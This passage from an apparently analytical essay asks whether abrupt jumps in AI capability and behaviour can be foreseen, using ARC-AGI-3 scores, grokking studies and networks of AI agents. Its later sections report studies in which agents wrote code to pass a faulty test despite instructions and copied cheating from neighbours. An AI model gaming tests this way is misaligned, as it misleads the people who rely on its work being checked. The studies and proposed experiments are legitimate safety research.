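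Scores this low are also hard to interpret. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves and earned 2% of the available points. A model that did the same in one game out of five and scored zero in the rest would score about 0.4% overall. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and even random moves occasionally complete it, so a few lucky first levels could account for the gap between the two models.

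The order of the two models did not predict the order of their successors either. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

ARC Prize found more useful differences by reading 160 records of the two earlier models' games. Opus 4.7 often settled on a wrong theory of the game and acted on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to turn it into a plan. Both also mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones such as Tetris. Reading the records revealed where each model was failing, but not how soon the failures would end.

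By late July, scores varied widely across models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from that month of 0.3% for xAI's Grok 4.5, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Opus 5. Their standard deviation is 15.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the two earlier models. Someone looking for a warning signal might have seen one in this spread, more than a month before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the record much further.

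Most of that rise was unavoidable, because scores cannot spread out much while they are all close to zero. One model pulling ahead is enough to increase the standard deviation, but by then the improvement has already started. The spread was even larger after the leading models had come close to the maximum score. Of the nine models with ARC-AGI-3 scores listed in October and November, four were above 97% and five were below 6%, for a standard deviation of about 51 points. Similarly, the variance in Fernández and Fort's simulated landscape was greatest when about half of the cells had already collapsed.

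ARC-AGI-2 scores were little help in predicting ARC-AGI-3 scores. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Opus 5 scored 90.4%, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Combining many benchmarks, as Ruan and colleagues did, might have given better predictions.

### How much of the score was the test setup

Some of the low scores resulted from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows a model each position and passes on its moves. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once a game became long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

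OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps its reasoning. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before each move. More effort did not always raise the score, since turning this reasoning off gave 35.2%, twice the score at the low setting.

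ARC Prize's public results mix the two harnesses. They list GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, at 100%, but it scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Part of the spread in such a list comes from the difference between harnesses, so a comparison of models has to use the same one throughout. Even then, a model that depends heavily on its earlier reasoning will look weaker on the standard harness than it would in normal use.

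### Steep improvement without a tipping point

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in ability, and it looks like one when scores are expressed as percentages. The table below gives the standard-harness scores of four successive OpenAI models, along with their log-odds.

| Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | −2.5 |
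| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 0.9 |

The gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 were nearly equal, at about 3.0 in log-odds each. A forecaster in July who assumed another step of the same size would have predicted 62% for GPT-6, which is close to the actual result. However, a line can be drawn through any two points, and successive releases need not improve by equal steps. The same method would have predicted about 97% for the model after GPT-6. The forecast also uses a short record of one developer's models, so it is no evidence that a comparison across developers at one date would have worked.

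A steep rise like this differs from a fold because an S-shaped performance curve has a single value for each level of capability, not two alternative states. Nothing on the curve is recovering from a disturbance, so there is no critical slowing down to detect, however steep the curve. A fitted curve can still predict when a score will rise, provided that some models' scores have already started to rise and no new kind of training changes the relation between capability and score.

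Ruan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Kearns all tried to predict scores, and judged their methods by how close the predictions came. To show that a statistic warns of abrupt improvements, a study would instead have to test whether it rises before them and stays flat, or rises much less, before gradual ones.

As a proposal, a researcher could run such a test on a family of models that a developer trained at several sizes on the same data, using the same harness for all of them and treating size as the control parameter. For each task, the researcher would record every completed level and subtract the smallest model's result, then compute the variance of these improvements across tasks. Repeating this for one set of tasks on which the family later improved abruptly and another on which it improved gradually would show how often the statistic gives a false alarm.

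Comparing models of different sizes within one family would avoid differences in data and harness. But the models would still have no steady state, so slow recovery could not explain a successful signal. Most families also have too few sizes, since a significant trend takes at least five, as with the maps of a lake. Comparing several families would show whether the trend is specific to one.

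## Repeated training runs and networks of AI agents

Two AI settings resemble the yeast experiments more closely than a comparison of released models does. Researchers can train one small network many times, which gives something like a set of isolated cultures. They can also let many copies of one model see each other's work, which gives something like the connected arrays.

### Networks that generalise late

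A neural network learns by adjusting its weights in small steps, each of which reduces its error on a few training examples, called a mini-batch. Some small networks first memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, then abruptly start getting new ones right long after the training error has levelled off. This is called grokking, and its timing can't be predicted from the training error.

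In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) looked for a warning of grokking on SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained a network of about 1.5 million weights 13 times on 2,048 commands, using five learning rates (the size of each training step) and up to three random seeds, which determine the starting weights. Twelve runs grokked, meaning they reached 98% accuracy on unseen commands in three evaluations in a row.

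The warning measure, the commutator defect, reflects how curved the error landscape is around the network's current weights. Xu took one training step on mini-batch A and then one on mini-batch B, returned to the starting weights, and repeated the steps in the opposite order. Both orders lead to the same weights if the landscape slopes evenly, but usually to different weights if it is curved. The defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the two step lengths. Xu counted a warning when the defect exceeded ten times its early level and passed a fixed floor.

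The warning came before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs, and the other run gave no warning. The average lead time at each learning rate was between 53% and 97% of the time to grokking, though in one run it was only 44%.

These leads are long mainly because the warning always came early. It appeared between steps 700 and 3,000, whereas grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. The three runs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ show how little the warning indicates about timing:

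| Seed | Warning at step | Grokking at step | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 44% |
| 2024 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 63% |
| 137 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 91% |

The same warning appeared at the same step in the last two runs, but grokking came 2,500 steps later in one and 14,500 steps later in the other.

The rate of false alarms is also unclear. Xu reports none among six control runs without weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero that helps networks grok. But Xu counted control runs that grokked, whereas a false alarm is a warning in a run that never does. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok. This is well past the tenfold threshold, although the fixed floor may have prevented a warning. Xu's companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization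 Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), acknowledges that the size of the defect can be used only in retrospect to separate tasks that grok from tasks that don't.

### Comparing runs at one step

Xu compared each run's defect over time with that run's early level, so this is a temporal signal. Comparing runs at one step would need many runs with identical settings, and Xu had at most three. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) shows that a few runs can mislead. Switching to a graphics processor seemed to cut the share of runs that grokked from 95% to 45%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared pairs of runs with the same seed.

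With 50 runs at one learning rate, a researcher could measure what share of the runs with a warning by step 1,500 later grokked, and how soon. Among the runs that never grokked, the share with a warning would be the false alarm rate.

The spread across training runs is harder to interpret than the spread across yeast cultures because a network in training has no steady state to return to. Its weights keep changing, so the spread includes differences in how far the runs have progressed as well as fluctuations. Once some runs have grokked, the spread in accuracy mostly reflects how many have, so a useful warning would have to come from the runs that have not.

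### Grokking as escape over a barrier

There may be no gradual approach to detect. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the network is stuck in a valley of the error landscape, with a better valley behind a ridge. The random choice of mini-batches jolts the weights, and eventually a run of jolts carries them over. The average waiting time τ then follows

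ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

where ΔE is the effective height of the ridge, τ₀ is a constant, and T, the strength of the noise, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the mini-batch size. If ΔE/T is 3, the wait is about 20 times τ₀. Doubling the mini-batch size halves T, and the wait becomes about 400 times τ₀.

They tested this on a network of 170 weights, simple enough to calculate where the valleys and ridges lie. From a random start, the network reached the better valley in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). When they started it in the poorer valley, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then jumped. Across five learning rates, with 50 runs at each, the logarithm of the waiting time rose almost linearly with 1/T, as the formula predicts.

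Such a jump can happen without critical slowing down beforehand. Ersoy and Wiesner kept the penalty on large weights constant during each wait, so the valley kept its shape. A small deviation therefore shrinks as fast just before the jump as it did thousands of epochs earlier, and variance and autocorrelation should not rise. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) gives the same reason for the debate over whether early warning signals are useful for purely noise-driven transitions.

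Noise can also cut a warning short when a system really is approaching a fold. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, show that near a fold the barrier shrinks as ε^(3/2), where ε is the distance to the fold, much faster than the recovery rate. When ε falls to a quarter of its value, recovery takes only twice as long, but the barrier falls to an eighth. If the ratio of barrier height to noise, ΔE/T, was 16, it is now 2, and the expected time before noise tips the system is more than 100,000 times shorter. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* calls this a "race against the clock", because the signals must appear before the system tips.

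Repeated runs can test whether grokking is an escape of this kind. If escape is equally likely at every moment, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose CV is 100%. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports much more regular grokking times, with a median CV of 8% and a maximum of 18% across ten settings with five seeds each. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports CVs between 22% and 71%, with three seeds per setting, for the time networks took to leave a flat region of the landscape. Those times were more random than the grokking times, but still less random than expected from a pure escape.

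A stronger objection is that networks can grok without this noise. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition without random mini-batches, using all the training data at every step, and the networks still grokked. The weight norm, the overall size of the weights, mattered most. When they held it at 85%, 100% and 115% of its usual value at grokking, the median time to grok was 1,492, 4,077 and 13,426 steps, respectively. Xu's results also suggest that the role of noise depends on the task, since adding noise sped up grokking on SCAN but had no effect on modular arithmetic.

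Noise-driven escape is a good explanation of grokking in networks that researchers deliberately trapped, but probably not of all grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that grokking may cover several mechanisms. In an ordinary run, weight decay gradually lowers the weight norm after memorisation, so the norm could act as a control parameter within the run. Replicates would then be more comparable at the same norm than at the same step. This would not work for every design, because the total norm matters much less in networks that rescale their internal signals.

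### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied groups of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an agent could stop and report the problem instead.

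The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Some networks arranged the agents on a 16 by 16 grid, and others linked them at random. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code.

On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share in the last round was 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none.

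Part of that gap could come from differences between networks and rounds. An agent in a network with warnings was less likely to have a cheating neighbour and also less likely to cheat, whether or not it copied anyone. But Vaid also tested copying directly in small teams. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents running this model therefore do copy cheating, though not every model does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

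In the first round, 11% of agents cheated. The planted agent had only six neighbours, or 3% of the 191 agents that could choose, so most of the cheating must have started independently. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated, while none of those with an empty record did.

### Alike neighbours and tipping points

Neighbouring yeast patches should become more alike near a tipping point, but agents that copy each other are alike even far from a tipping point. Suppose each cheat leads to 0.5 further cheats on average in the next round. One cheat then produces 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two cheats in total, and the chain dies out. A map would still show strong clustering, because the cheats sit next to each other. At an average of 0.9 the total is ten, and it grows without limit only once the average reaches 1. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility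 in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) finds a similar threshold in simulations, where outbreaks became more likely as agents had more links, especially once the spread factor passed one.

Copying can become widespread without an abrupt shift. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. On a sparse network, a post about gun rights jumped to 73% of agents once about 1.6% had started sharing it. On the same network, three other posts spread gradually as the initial fraction of sharers increased.

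De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested for a tipping point with 50 agents that could all see each other's opinions. They added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinions, in steps and then removed them in steps. For one pair of opinions, the group switched sides at a different point on the way back. When they added 35 stubborn agents and later removed them, the group kept its new opinion. Vaid did not remove the planted agent, so that experiment cannot show whether cheating would have continued without it.

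The equations that De Marzo and colleagues fitted also suggest that such a group should slow down before it switches. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 to 1, and β the strength of conformity. If all agents updated at once, the φ of the yeast model would be β(1 − m²), which reaches 1 at the fold. For β = 1.5, a group with a settled majority has φ = 0.39 when the agents have no bias of their own, and φ reaches 1 at a bias of 0.14 against the majority. *Human Values Matter* (2026) uses lag-1 autocorrelation to look for slowing in a simulated society of language models, and cites the 2012 yeast experiment.

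### A proposal for measuring recovery length among agents

A researcher could measure recovery length on Vaid's grid. One column of 16 agents would always cheat, like the bad patch of yeast. The researcher would track the share of cheats in each column at increasing distances until the shares stopped changing, then repeat the experiment with one condition changed. A suitable condition is the share of cheats marked as accepted in the record, since Vaid found that agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones.

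On this grid, each agent has two neighbours in its own column and two in each adjacent column. If φ is the average number of new cheats that one cheat causes in the next round, the daily-step formula for yeast applies with D = 2/3. It gives these illustrative values, after subtracting the cheating that would occur anyway:

| φ | Recovery length | Cheating 1 column away | 2 columns away | 3 columns away |
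|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 columns | 21% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 columns | 34% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 columns | 57% | 32% | 18% |

The formula assumes that each cheating neighbour adds the same amount to an agent's chance of cheating, which is at best roughly true where cheats are rare. For most distances, a single network has 32 agents, counting both sides of the column. If the true cheating rate were 4%, an estimate from one network would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the researcher would need a dozen networks to reduce it to about one point.

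Several features of the design would matter:

- The control networks should replace the cheating column with honest agents whose code fails the test, because seeing failures also leads some agents to cheat.
- The links should follow the grid, because in a random network with six links each, nearly every agent is within four steps of every other and there is little distance to measure.
- The runs should last longer than Vaid's, in which cheating was still rising in the last round.
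- Every condition should use the same set of problems. On Vaid's second problem nobody cheated, so the recovery length there would have been zero.

Every agent on the grid also has six neighbours, so none is better connected than another. In networks where some agents have many more links than others, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on their positions. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that this share was 3% when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the least connected ones.

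A growing recovery length would not prove that a tipping point was near, because the formula gives the same growth whether the network jumps to cheating or fills with cheats gradually. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to push the condition past the point where cheating takes over, then reverse it and replace the cheating column, as De Marzo and colleagues did with their stubborn agents. The column could also set off the takeover early, as a hole can in van de Leemput's landscapes.

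Running twelve networks at six levels of the condition for 20 rounds would take about 350,000 agent sessions, while Vaid's 17 experiments together used about 20,000. Baumann and Starnini suggest a smaller first step. They asked single agents the same question 200 times for each number of sharing contacts, and the measured responses predicted most of what full networks of agents did. With six neighbours there are seven cases, from no cheating neighbours to six, so the same approach would take 8,400 sessions for all six levels. The researcher could simulate the grid from those responses and run live networks only at the levels where the simulated recovery length changed most.
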